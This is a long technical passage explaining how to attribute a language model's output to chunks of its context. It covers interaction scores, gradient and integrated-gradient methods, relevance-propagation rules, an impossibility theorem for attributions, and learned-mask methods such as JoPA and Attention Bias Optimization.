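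*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses methods that stay closer to the real input. One of them, C-LIME, fits a linear model but removes only a few chunks at a time, and limits the number of runs to a multiple of the number of chunks, such as ten runs per chunk. The paper also uses a local version of the Shapley value that varies only the chunks near the one being scored.

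Both choices cause the methods to miss some repeated facts. If C-LIME removes at most two chunks at once and three state the same fact, one copy always remains and all three score zero. The local Shapley value never removes a sentence together with a copy several pages away. This trade-off seems unavoidable, because a method can detect that a repeated fact matters only by testing inputs that lack every copy, and the more copies there are, the more those inputs differ from the real one.

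### Scoring the interaction itself

A single number per chunk can't distinguish chunks that replace each other from chunks that need each other. A score for the pair can:

I(A, B) = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither).

If either chunk alone is enough for the answer, I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the answer needs both, I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The value of I can also depend on which other chunks are present, so *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which scores blocks of input to robot-control models, averages it over many selections of the other blocks.

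A negative interaction can mean that two chunks repeat each other or that one switches the other off. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that existing interaction scores don't distinguish between these two cases. In the second case, A might give a date and B might say that the date is wrong. The table compares this case with the others.

| Case | Target with neither, A, B, both | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Shapley or linear fit (A, B) | Interaction |
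|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| The answer needs both | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Each adds half | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| B cancels A | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 | −1 |

The interaction also depends on the scale of the target. Suppose each of two chunks multiplies the odds of the answer by 20, so their effects on the log-odds add up. If the odds start at 1 to 1, the first chunk raises the probability from 50% to 95% and the second raises it to 99.8%, which looks like redundancy. If the odds start at 1 to 400, the first chunk raises the probability from 0.2% to 5% and the second raises it to 50%, which looks as if the chunks depend on each other. An interaction score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the target was a probability or a log-probability.

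### Finding interactions among many chunks

A context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and 152,096 triples, too many to test one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the important ones without listing them all. They write the target as a sum with one coefficient F(T) for every set T of chunks:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T).

The coefficient for a set of chunks T is added if an even number of the chunks in T are present, and subtracted if the number is odd. If either A or B is enough for the answer, the coefficients for A, B and the pair are all −0.25. If the answer needs both chunks, the coefficients for A and B are still −0.25, but the coefficient for the pair is 0.25.

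This also explains why averaging can't separate the two cases. The weight of chunk i in a uniform linear fit is −2F({i}), which leaves out the coefficients of all larger sets. The Shapley value adds the coefficients of sets of three, five and other odd sizes, but the coefficients of pairs cancel out.

SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that they belong to small sets of chunks. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which chunks to mask, so that the pattern of changes in the output can be used to identify the responsible set. At its main setting, this takes about 31,000 runs for an input of 100 chunks.

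Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs roughly tenfold with *ProxySPEX*, which masks random subsets of features, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the results, and reads the interaction coefficients off the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full ensemble. In tests on film reviews and image captions, with words and image patches as the features, they found that important interactions are usually hierarchical. When a set of features had one of the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one member did too.

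For 100 chunks, their experiments would use about 1,300 to 5,300 runs, far more than ContextCite's 32. The trees also do poorly when a large set of chunks matters but its smaller subsets don't.

### How common are interactions?

Kang and colleagues tested several fits on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They used sentences as the chunks and Llama 3.2 3B as the model, and based the target on the log-probability of the model's original answer. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the target that each fit explained on random subsets of the sentences.

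| Sentences in the input | Single sentences only | With pairs | With pairs and triples | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | 0.57 |
| 64–127 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.63 |

Scores for single sentences explained about half of the variation or less, and adding scores for pairs explained another 14 to 25 percentage points. Kernel SHAP did much worse, with an R² between −1.09 and 0.23. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are meant to add up to the full output, not to predict the output on random subsets.

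In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, people marked three sentences as necessary for the answer. SPEX ranked those three as the most important three-way interaction, which separate scores for each sentence could not have shown.

These figures probably overstate how much interactions matter in ordinary documents. The questions were written to require several facts together, and the researchers replaced missing sentences with "unknown word" tokens, which made nearly all inputs off-distribution for the general Gemma model in the previous section. Some of the apparent interactions may be reactions to so many placeholders. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who delete sentences and predict log-odds, report that linear surrogates are often faithful. They mostly judge this by whether the surrogate ranks altered contexts correctly, which is easier than predicting the size of each change.

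Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, avoided sampling by using a very small problem. The question was "3+2=", and the prompt could also contain one of seven instructions and any combination of ten worked examples, five of them false. They ran all 8,192 combinations on Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B and measured how the probability of "5" changed relative to the bare question.

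A regression with one term per component explained 72% of the variation for Mistral and 76% for GPT-OSS. Adding interactions between up to four examples raised this to 85% and 80%. A separate selection procedure kept mostly pairs that included a false example. When both examples were false, the interaction was usually positive (11 of 14 pairs for Mistral and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS), so two false examples tended to do less damage than the sum of their separate effects. The single-term weights also correlated with Shapley values at 0.97 and 0.997, as expected if interactions among three or more components were weak.

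A chunk can also help more when other chunks are present. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent's instructions and found 183 violations of diminishing returns, cases where a component helped more when added to a larger set than to a smaller one. Choosing components one at a time by their immediate benefit was therefore unreliable.

A full search for interactions is often unnecessary. If two chunks look like copies, or one seems to rely on the other, and their leave-one-out scores are known, a single run with both removed is enough. Their interaction in the real input is the sum of the two leave-one-out scores minus the loss from removing both. In the bridge example, if removing either mention of the year causes a loss of 0.1 and removing both causes a loss of 3.0, the interaction is −2.8. Because the other sentences stay in place,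 this test is much closer to the real input than one that removes half of the text.

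## What does a gradient say about a chunk?

Each removal score requires at least one extra run of the model, and testing chunks in pairs requires more. Gradient methods score all the tokens of an input from one ordinary run and one backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust a model's weights. The scores measure how the scalar target responds to very small changes in the token embeddings. Most problems with gradient scores arise because deleting a paragraph is a much larger change.

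### Two scores from one expansion

Let eₜ be the embedding of token t, and let gₜ be the gradient of the scalar target f with respect to it. The gradient has one entry for each number in the embedding, giving the rate at which f changes as that number increases. If the embedding changes by a small amount δ and everything else stays fixed, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(eₜ + δ) ≈ f(eₜ) + gₜ · δ,

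where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

The gradient norm, ‖gₜ‖, is the length of gₜ. Among all changes of a small length ε, a change along the gradient raises f the most, by about ε‖gₜ‖. The norm therefore measures how strongly the target can respond to a small change at that token. It has no sign, so it can't show whether the token helps or hurts the answer, and the direction of the strongest response may not lead to any real word.

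Gradient times input estimates how much the target drops when the embedding is set to zero. This change is δ = −eₜ, so the expansion gives an estimated drop of gₜ · eₜ. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (2, 1) and (1, 2), and both have the gradient (0.3, −0.4), whose norm is 0.5. Gradient times input is 0.2 for the first token and −0.5 for the second, so by this estimate zeroing the first would lower the target and zeroing the second would raise it.

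If we replace zero with any other reference rₜ, the score becomes gₜ · (eₜ − rₜ). Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, applies the same formula to internal activations.

### What a small change leaves out

With one more term of the expansion, the drop from zeroing an embedding is

gₜ · eₜ − ½ eₜᵀHeₜ,

plus smaller corrections if the series behaves well, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Gradient times input keeps only the first term. It is accurate if the target is close to a straight line over the whole distance from the embedding to zero, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that ordinary training gives a model no incentive to be locally linear. A user may also have no way of checking whether it is.

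The best-known failure of gradient scores is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a chunk can determine the answer and still have almost no gradient if it supplies more evidence than it takes to saturate some part of the network.

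Saturation also occurs at the output. Suppose α scales the embeddings of the sentence that gives the bridge's opening year, from 0 (blank) to 1 (the real sentence), and the log-odds of "1932" are 10α − 3. The probability p of "1932" is then 4.7% with the sentence blank and 99.9% with it present, so blanking the sentence lowers log p by 3.05. But the derivative of log p with respect to the log-odds is 1 − p, or 0.0009 at the real input. Gradient times input therefore gives 10 × 0.0009, or about 0.009, which is less than 1/300 of the actual drop.

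If the answer is a single token and only two answers are plausible, the factor 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability, shrinks every chunk's score equally and doesn't change the ranking. In a longer response, each token has its own factor. Tokens with probability near 1 contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the chunk that made the year nearly certain can rank below one that slightly affected the phrasing. Taking the gradient of a logit difference avoids this saturation from the softmax, but activations inside the network can still saturate.

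Gradients also share leave-one-out's difficulty with repetition. Let x₁ and x₂ scale chunks A and B. The function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ describes a target that either chunk alone can bring to 1, and x₁x₂ describes one that needs both. At the real input, where x₁ = x₂ = 1, gradient times input gives both chunks a score of 0 for the first function and 1 for the second. These match the leave-one-out scores because each function is linear in each variable when the other is fixed.

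Even a perfect estimate of the effect of zeroing a chunk would differ from the effect of deleting it. A zeroed token still takes up its position, so the text after it doesn't move, and the model still processes a vector that matches no word.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that satisfies a condition they call sensitivity: if the input and the reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Their solution collects gradients along the whole route from the reference to the input. With e for all the embeddings together and r for the reference input,

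IGₜ = (eₜ − rₜ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ₜ f(r + α(e − r)) dα,

where ∇ₜ is the gradient with respect to token t's embedding. In practice, the experimenter makes a series of mixtures of r and e, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients, and takes the dot product with eₜ − rₜ.

The scores of all the tokens add up to f(e) − f(r), a property called completeness. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate Σ (eₜ − rₜ) · ∇ₜf as α increases, and integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in f.

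In the bridge example, integrated gradients gives the sentence the full 3.05. Nearly all of this comes from the first half of the path, where the model's prediction is still uncertain. The result depends on the number of steps and where the gradients are taken. Averaging ten gradients at α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 gives only 2.58, and a hundred steps give 3.00, but ten gradients at the midpoints of the intervals give 3.05. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs and adding steps if they don't. This checks only the arithmetic, since a method that gave the entire difference to the first token would also pass.

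Like averaging over random contexts, averaging gradients along the path can fail to distinguish a case where either chunk alone suffices from one where the answer needs both. For the two functions of chunks A and B, if the path starts from a reference where both chunks are blank, then x₁ = x₂ = α along it. The gradient with respect to either variable is 1 − α if either chunk alone suffices and α if the answer needs both. Both gradients average to 0.5, so each chunk scores 0.5 in both cases, as with the Shapley value.

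Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can give different scores, though. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller value all along the path, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1. The Shapley value gives each variable 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two methods somewhat subjective, but they worry that the Shapley value's mixtures of real and reference features may be unlike anything in training. With text, the same concern applies to the path used by integrated gradients, since an embedding halfway between zero and "bridge" isn't a word.

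### The reference changes the answer

Sarpong and Commey calculate integrated gradients for the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), using two references. From (0, 0), the scores are 0.5 and 0.5, which split the effect of adding both features. From (1, 0), where the first feature already has its real value, the scores are 0 and 1, which give the effect of adding only the second.

If the question keeps its real embeddings in the reference, its tokens score zero, and the chunks' scores divide up only the difference that the context makes. If the experimenter holds the response fixed, its tokens can keep their real embeddings too, so that earlier response tokens don't receive part of the score.

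Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using zero embeddings for the rest of the input. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings of small magnitude, so a zero embedding represents the least possible importance. They concede that an all-zero vector is not a valid input to a text model.

Many current models normalise the vectors that each layer reads, roughly by dividing each vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) then becomes (0.6, 0.8), and so does (0.03, 0.04). Fading a token's embedding therefore hardly changes what the first attention layer reads until the embedding is almost zero, when the layer's input changes abruptly. Evenly spaced steps can miss much of that change.

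*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, uses the mask token's embedding as the reference for the company's diffusion model, Steerling-8B. The paper takes a trained mask to mean "no information here", so the score measures how the output changes as each token goes from that state to its actual value. According to the paper, ordinary left-to-right models have no such reference.

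The argument is convincing about the two ends of the path, but the paper describes the whole path as states that the model was trained on, which seems too strong. The model was trained on masks and real tokens, but not on vectors 40% of the way from one to the other. A mask can also affect how a diffusion model uses the rest of its context, as the experiments with extra masks after the question showed.

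Fine-tuning may be able to give ordinary models the reference they lack. The paper cites earlier work that added masks during fine-tuning, which teaches an existing model to handle them. But this changes the model, so the resulting scores may not hold for the original.

For an ordinary model, the reference can also be real text, such as a version of the context with different facts and the same number of tokens, so that both ends of the path are natural inputs. This is worthwhile only if the two versions differ in several chunks. If they differ in only one, completeness means that chunk's score is f(e) − f(r), which can be computed by running the model twice, without gradients.

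### From token scores to a chunk score

Gradient methods score each token, or each number in an embedding, and these scores can be combined into one score per chunk in several ways. For gradient times input, the Taylor expansion supports a signed sum, because the estimated drop when every token in a chunk moves to zero at once is the sum of the separate values gₜ · eₜ. For integrated gradients, signed sums keep completeness, so the chunk scores still add up to f(e) − f(r). Sundararajan and colleagues grouped scores this way for a model of molecules, where bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction and all other pairs −3%.

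The natural way to combine token gradient norms into a chunk score is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. This measures the output's strongest response to a small change of fixed total length spread across the chunk. Adding the norms instead lets every token change by that length, so a chunk with more tokens gets a larger total change.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Take three chunks with these token scores:

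- The first has four tokens, with scores of 1.5, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.2.
- The second is irrelevant, and has 60 tokens that score 0.05 or −0.05, half of each.
- The third has ten tokens. It gives the right year, which scores 2.0, and then a different year from another source, which scores −1.9. The other eight tokens score 0.

| Chunk | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Mean absolute score | Largest absolute score | Root of summed squares |
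|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and relevant | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Long and irrelevant | 0 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Two conflicting years | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The absolute sum ranks the irrelevant chunk above the short relevant one, because its 60 small errors add up and cannot cancel. The mean corrects for length but scores a long paragraph with one decisive sentence too low. The maximum scores that paragraph highly but misses evidence spread over many tokens.

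The signed sum gives the chunk with two conflicting years a score of only 0.1. This may correctly estimate the effect of removing the whole chunk, since the two years nearly offset each other, but it would badly mislead someone looking for passages that influenced the answer. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately, here 2.0 and −1.9, avoids the problem and requires no extra computation.

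Cancellation can also happen earlier, within a token, because the dot product adds positive and negative terms across the entries of the embedding. Code that takes absolute values before that addition produces a different score under the same name. Influences on different parts of a response can cancel too. The gradient of a summed log-probability is the sum of the gradients for each response token, so one backward pass covers the whole response but allows this cancellation. Scoring each response token separately and adding the absolute values prevents it, and so gives a different result.

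Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that attribution methods also differ in the average size of their scores. A score of 0.3 from one method therefore can't be compared directly with a 0.3 from another.

### Correcting the backward pass

Some methods keep the single backward pass but change the rules for the parts of a transformer where ordinary gradients assign credit badly. Most of these rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output's value and passes it back through the network. Each layer divides the amount it receives among its inputs so that the total stays the same. In a purely linear network, this gives the same scores as leave-one-out.

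Attention breaks that equality because it multiplies a weight, which sets how much a position contributes, by a value vector, which holds the content contributed, and both depend on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, their product is 2. Gradient times input assigns 2 to each, so the total doubles to 4. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, assigns 1 to each, then passes the weight's share back through the softmax to the tokens that determined the weight.

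The earlier *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the attention weights as constants, so the value gets the full 2. A phrase that only directs attention elsewhere, such as "see the second report", then gets no credit for doing so. The paper also treats the divisor in the normalisation layers as a constant. Without that change, gradient times input passes no credit through such a layer, because scaling the layer's input doesn't change its output.

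*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP amounts to gradient times input with modified products, normalisation and activation functions. It leaves the linear layers unchanged, so these rules don't require special software for every layer.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes that GIM (gradient interaction modifications) also changes the backward rules. GIM addresses redundancy within attention. If several positions carry the same clue and one of them loses attention, the softmax shifts its weight to the others, so the output barely changes and each position's gradient is small. GIM adjusts the gradients to compensate, so it isn't meant to estimate the effect of a single deletion, for which a small score would be correct.

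Ordinary gradients are the same for any two networks that compute the same function, but scores from modified rules can differ. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for AttnLRP's rule for products, which splits a product's score equally between its two factors. In the paper's example, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the three numbers get 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 and 4 first. In either order, setting any one of them to zero lowers the output by 24, and integrated gradients from zero gives 8 to each. The proof concerns products without a softmax between them. The paper suggests, but doesn't prove, that standard attention may have the same problem.

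They also question the rule for the softmax, which relies on a first-order approximation. Suppose two positions each have an attention score of 10 before the softmax, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Lowering one score to 0 reduces that position's weight to almost nothing. The gradient of the weight is 0.25, so a linear estimate predicts a fall of 2.5, although the weight can't fall by more than 0.5. In tests on film-review classifiers, You and colleagues found that treating attention weights as constants matched leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did. Most of the benefit came from the middle and later layers. Crediting attention weights doesn't seem to help predict the effects of deletions, though it can still be right for other purposes.

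### Jacobian Scopes

Jacobian Scopes, by Liu and colleagues, keeps the standard backward pass but changes the quantity it differentiates. Let y be the final hidden vector, from which the model computes its logits, and let Jₜ be the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to token t's embedding. For a chosen direction v, the token's score is ‖vᵀJₜ‖, the most that y can move along v per unit of a small change to the embedding. If v is the vector that produces the logit of one output token, the score is the ordinary gradient norm for that logit.

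To score influence on the whole predicted distribution, the obvious target would be the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the original. But that divergence is zero at the unaltered input, which is its minimum, so its gradient there is zero for every token. Liu and colleagues use its curvature instead. With W for the matrix that turns y into logits and p for the predicted probabilities, they compute

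F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

and take v to be the direction in which F is largest, its leading eigenvector. A small step along this direction changes the distribution more than an equal step along any other. For the model's confidence, v is the direction of y itself, since lengthening y scales up all the logits together.

Each version needs one backward pass. In token-removal tests, the versions for the distribution and for confidence beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. All three measure sensitivity to small changes, so saturation can affect them. Because they are norms, they don't show whether a chunk supports or opposes the output.

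### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Integrated gradients satisfies several appealing conditions, and it is tempting to assume that a method with such properties must be informative about the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that two of these conditions can prevent a method from answering simple questions. Their argument has four premises:

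1. The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the reference, or minus an average over several references.
2. The method is linear. In particular, if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, each of a single feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
3. The class of possible models is moderately rich. It has to include functions made of several straight pieces, which neural networks can easily produce.
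4. The question concerns the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether the output rises when a feature increases slightly, and leaves the model free to behave differently further away.

From these premises, they show that no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. For any such rule, the lowest probability of answering "yes" among models for which "yes" is correct, plus the lowest probability of answering "no" among models for which "no" is correct, is at most 1. A coin toss also achieves a total of 1.

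A case with one feature shows why. The reference is 0 and the input is 1. One model computes f(x) = x. Another model's output rises twice as fast until it reaches 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. Both outputs go from 0 to 1 between the reference and the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. Near the input, however, increasing x raises the first output and lowers the second. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because either function can be one term in a larger sum, and swapping one for the other doesn't change any feature's score.

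The theorem limits the conclusions that a reader can safely draw from the scores, but it is a worst-case result over the whole class of models. It doesn't show that integrated gradients is usually wrong about a particular language model, or that trained models often resemble the second function. It also doesn't apply to every attribution method. Integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, although Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

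Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the plain gradient, which is not complete, can answer the local question if the change is small enough. In the example, the gradients at x = 1 are 1 and −2, which distinguish the two models. Arora and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't cover their method, which learns an ordering of a model's internal components by optimising a stated objective. The theorem also doesn't cover leave-one-out scores, since they needn't add up to any fixed total.

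The fact that the theorem doesn't apply to a method is weak evidence for the method, because the theorem doesn't apply to random scores either. The reply by Arora and colleagues rests more on their second point, that their method optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. That recommendation is to define the question first and then, where possible, answer it by running the model on the relevant inputs. Someone who wants to know whether an answer stays the same without a particular paragraph can delete the paragraph and rerun the model, using gradients to decide which paragraphs to try first.

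## How can chunk importance be learned by optimising a mask?

Shortening a long context means choosing which chunks to keep. Scoring each chunk separately is only a rough guide, because the three chunks that score highest alone may not be the best three together. A long input has too many possible sets of chunks to test one by one, so mask methods give each chunk an adjustable weight and use an optimiser to search for a good set.

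### The general recipe

Each chunk i has a weight mᵢ between 0, which makes the chunk absent, and 1, which leaves it unchanged. The model's parameters stay fixed while the optimiser repeats four steps:

1. Apply the current weights to the input.
2. Run the model with the response held fixed, and compute the scalar target f(m).
3. Combine the target with a penalty on the size of the mask to get a single number, the loss.
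4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

A sentence is normally either in the text or not, so a weight of 0.4 needs a definition. One option is to mix each token's embedding eₜ with the reference rₜ, so that token t in chunk i enters the model as mᵢeₜ + (1 − mᵢ)rₜ. The other is to scale attention by adding log mᵢ to the token's attention score before the softmax. This multiplies the token's share of the attention by mᵢ, and the softmax then rescales all the shares to add up to 1. If two tokens each have a share of 0.5 and one gets a weight of 0.2, its share falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17.

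With mixed embeddings, the derivative of f with respect to mᵢ is the sum of (eₜ − rₜ) · ∇ₜf over the chunk's tokens, which is the chunk's gradient-times-input score. An optimiser that starts with every weight at 1 therefore begins with the ordinary gradient scores. Later steps compute the same quantity on partly masked inputs. If two sentences repeat a fact, both have a gradient near zero at first, but once the weight of one has dropped, the gradient of the other grows.

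### Keeping the answer or destroying it

Preserving the output with few chunks and destroying it by removing few require opposite losses:

- keep: −f(m) + λ Σ mᵢ
- remove: f(m) + λ Σ (1 − mᵢ)

The number λ is the penalty for keeping a chunk. If f is a log-probability and λ is 0.3, a chunk is worth keeping only if it makes the response at least 1.35 times as likely (e^0.3 ≈ 1.35), given the other chunks in the mask.

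The keep loss looks for a sufficient set, and the remove loss for a set that the output can't do without. They give different results for the two chunks A and B from the section on repetition, where the target is 1 if the model gives the answer and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.3, the best masks are:

| Case | Chunks to keep | Chunks to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | A or B | both |
| The answer needs both | both | A or B |

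In the first row, keeping one chunk gives a loss of −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, compared with −0.4 for keeping both and 0 for keeping neither. Shapley values and linear fits give each chunk 0.5 in both rows, so they can't distinguish the rows, but running both searches can. However, each row contains a tie, and a single search finds only one of the tied masks.

The keep loss also tends to drop chunks that count against the answer. Suppose the input gives a bridge's opening year as 1932 in one sentence and 1951 in another. The model gives "1932" a probability of 0.60 with both sentences and 0.95 without the second. Dropping the second sentence lowers the penalty by λ and raises the target, so the mask marks it as unimportant even though it strongly affected the output. A loss based on the distance between f(m) and the original value of f would avoid this, because it penalises a rise as much as a fall.

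### From images to text

Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi introduced both objectives for image classifiers in 2017. Their mask blurred parts of a picture, and they searched for either the smallest region that lowered the predicted class's score when blurred or the smallest region that was enough to maintain the score. They found that an unrestricted mask could change the classifier's output with fine patterns that hid nothing recognisable, so they made their masks coarse and smooth.

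Nicola De Cao and colleagues brought learned masks to language models in 2020 with DiffMask. They objected to searching for a separate mask for every input because the search can find that a word is removable even when the model had no information showing this as it processed the text, and may well have used the word. DiffMask instead trains a small network on many examples to predict, from the model's hidden states, which tokens can be dropped. The methods below search for a separate mask for each input, so the objection applies to them too. Even if a small set of chunks is sufficient for the output, the model may have used much more of the input.

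### Masks that reach exactly zero

The user needs a set of chunks, so each weight should end at 0 or 1. Gradient descent often leaves weights in between, and the penalty Σ mᵢ penalises small weights only slightly. For example, if the reference is zero and layer inputs are normalised, a chunk with a weight of 0.01 can give the first attention layer almost the same input as it would with a weight of 1, while adding only 0.01λ to the loss. Rounding its weight down to 0 might remove the sentence that the answer depends on.

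Many methods address this with the hard-concrete distribution, which Christos Louizos and colleagues developed in 2018 for removing unneeded parts of neural networks. It turns each weight into a random draw that often equals exactly 0 or exactly 1. In the version that Arora and colleagues describe, adapted here to chunks, each chunk has one learned number a, and its weight comes from four steps:

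1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ(log(u/(1 − u))/β + a), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the amount of noise.
3. Stretch the result to 1.2s − 0.1, which lies between −0.1 and 1.1.
4. Replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

With β = 2/3 and a = 0, the weight is exactly 0 in 17% of draws and exactly 1 in another 17%. Raising a to 3 changes these figures to 3% and 60%. Only draws strictly between 0 and 1 give the optimiser a gradient from the target, which it uses to decide whether to raise or lower a.

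The penalty can now count chunks instead of adding up weights. The probability that a chunk's weight is above 0 is σ(β(a + log 11)), which is a smooth function of a. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of chunks that are at least partly present. A weight of 0.01 therefore adds as much to the penalty as a weight of 1.

A simpler alternative is to compute each weight as σ(s/τ), where s is a learned score, and lower the temperature τ during training. In one method that Arora and colleagues tested, τ falls from 50 to 0.1. A score of 2 then gives a weight of 0.51 at the start and almost exactly 1 at the end.

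### JoPA: searching among whole masks

Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *JoPA* (joint prompt attribution), search for the k tokens whose joint removal most lowers the probability of the original response. This is the remove objective with a fixed number of masked tokens instead of a penalty. They avoid fractional weights because, they argue, optimising a continuous mask takes too many backward passes in a large model, and rounding the result can introduce a large error.

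The paper uses the example prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Removing either "doctor" or "patient" alone changes little, because the remaining word still suggests the other. The paper reports that scoring one token at a time ranks "his" highest.

The search works as follows:

1. With every token present, compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the mask, and take its absolute value for each token.
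2. Mask the k tokens with the largest values.
3. Pick one masked token and one unmasked token at random, favouring large values in both cases, and swap them.
4. Run the model. Keep the swap if it lowers the probability of the response, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times.

Only the first step needs a backward pass. Two choices seem less than ideal. Taking absolute values means the starting set can include tokens that make the response less likely. Favouring large values among the masked tokens means the search most often tries to restore the tokens there was most reason to mask. Step 4 rejects bad swaps, so these choices require extra runs but don't make the result worse.

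Chang and colleagues prove that, with enough steps, no single swap can improve the final set. This guarantee is weak in the situation the method is meant for. Suppose k is 2 and the response has a probability of 0.9. Chunks A and B repeat a fact, so masking either one leaves the probability unchanged, but masking both lowers it to 0.1. Masking C or D lowers it by 0.1 each. A and B have gradients near zero, so the search starts by masking C and D, which gives 0.7. Every swap then restores C or D and masks only one of A and B, which raises the probability to 0.8, so the search rejects it and never reaches the set containing both A and B.

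The method should work better when removing one copy has at least a small effect, as with "doctor" and "patient". With chunks instead of tokens, a search may not be necessary, because twenty paragraphs contain 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, few enough to test them all if the answer matters.

Chang and colleagues tested JoPA on about 110 prompts from each of three datasets, masking three tokens per prompt. They compared it with several methods, including the leave-one-out scorer in the software library Captum. With Llama 2 7B on news texts, the average probability per response token fell to 60% of its original value under JoPA and to 91% under Captum. With Vicuna 7B, the figures were 32% and 38%. JoPA did best in all six combinations of model and dataset, but it has a built-in advantage because it searches for masks that lower this probability.

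Letting the model write a new response to the masked prompt gives better evidence, because JoPA doesn't optimise this directly. On questions about mental health, Llama 2's new responses had an overlap score of 0.40 with the original responses under JoPA, 0.49 under Captum and 0.62 after masking random tokens. JoPA's search took about 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for Captum. Chang and colleagues attribute Captum's times to regenerating the output at each step, which a leave-one-out score with a fixed response doesn't require.

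JoPA returns a set rather than a ranking. Running it for several values of k gives more detail, but the best pair might not include the best single chunk.

### Attention Bias Optimization: what would more attention do?

*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) adjusts attention instead of hiding text. In one experiment, the researchers used a long prompt containing three conflicting passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model initially gave "Yin" the highest probability. When the researchers added a growing bias to the attention scores of the message containing "Vin", the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and it became the model's answer.

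Their method, Attention Bias Optimization, learns such a bias for every token. Token i has one number αᵢ, which the method adds to that token's attention score in every head (one of several attention units that work in parallel within a layer) and every layer. For a target token y and an input x, the loss is

L(α) = −log p(y | x, α) + λ Σ σ(αᵢ).

The first term rewards biases that make the target more likely. The second is a penalty meant to keep most biases low. The learned bias is the token's attribution score. Zhang and colleagues first tried a separate bias for each head and layer, but this didn't make the scores more accurate, and interactions between layers made the optimisation slower and unstable. They also decided against adding the model's original attention to the learned bias, because attention often reflects a token's position or grammatical role rather than its influence on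 the answer.

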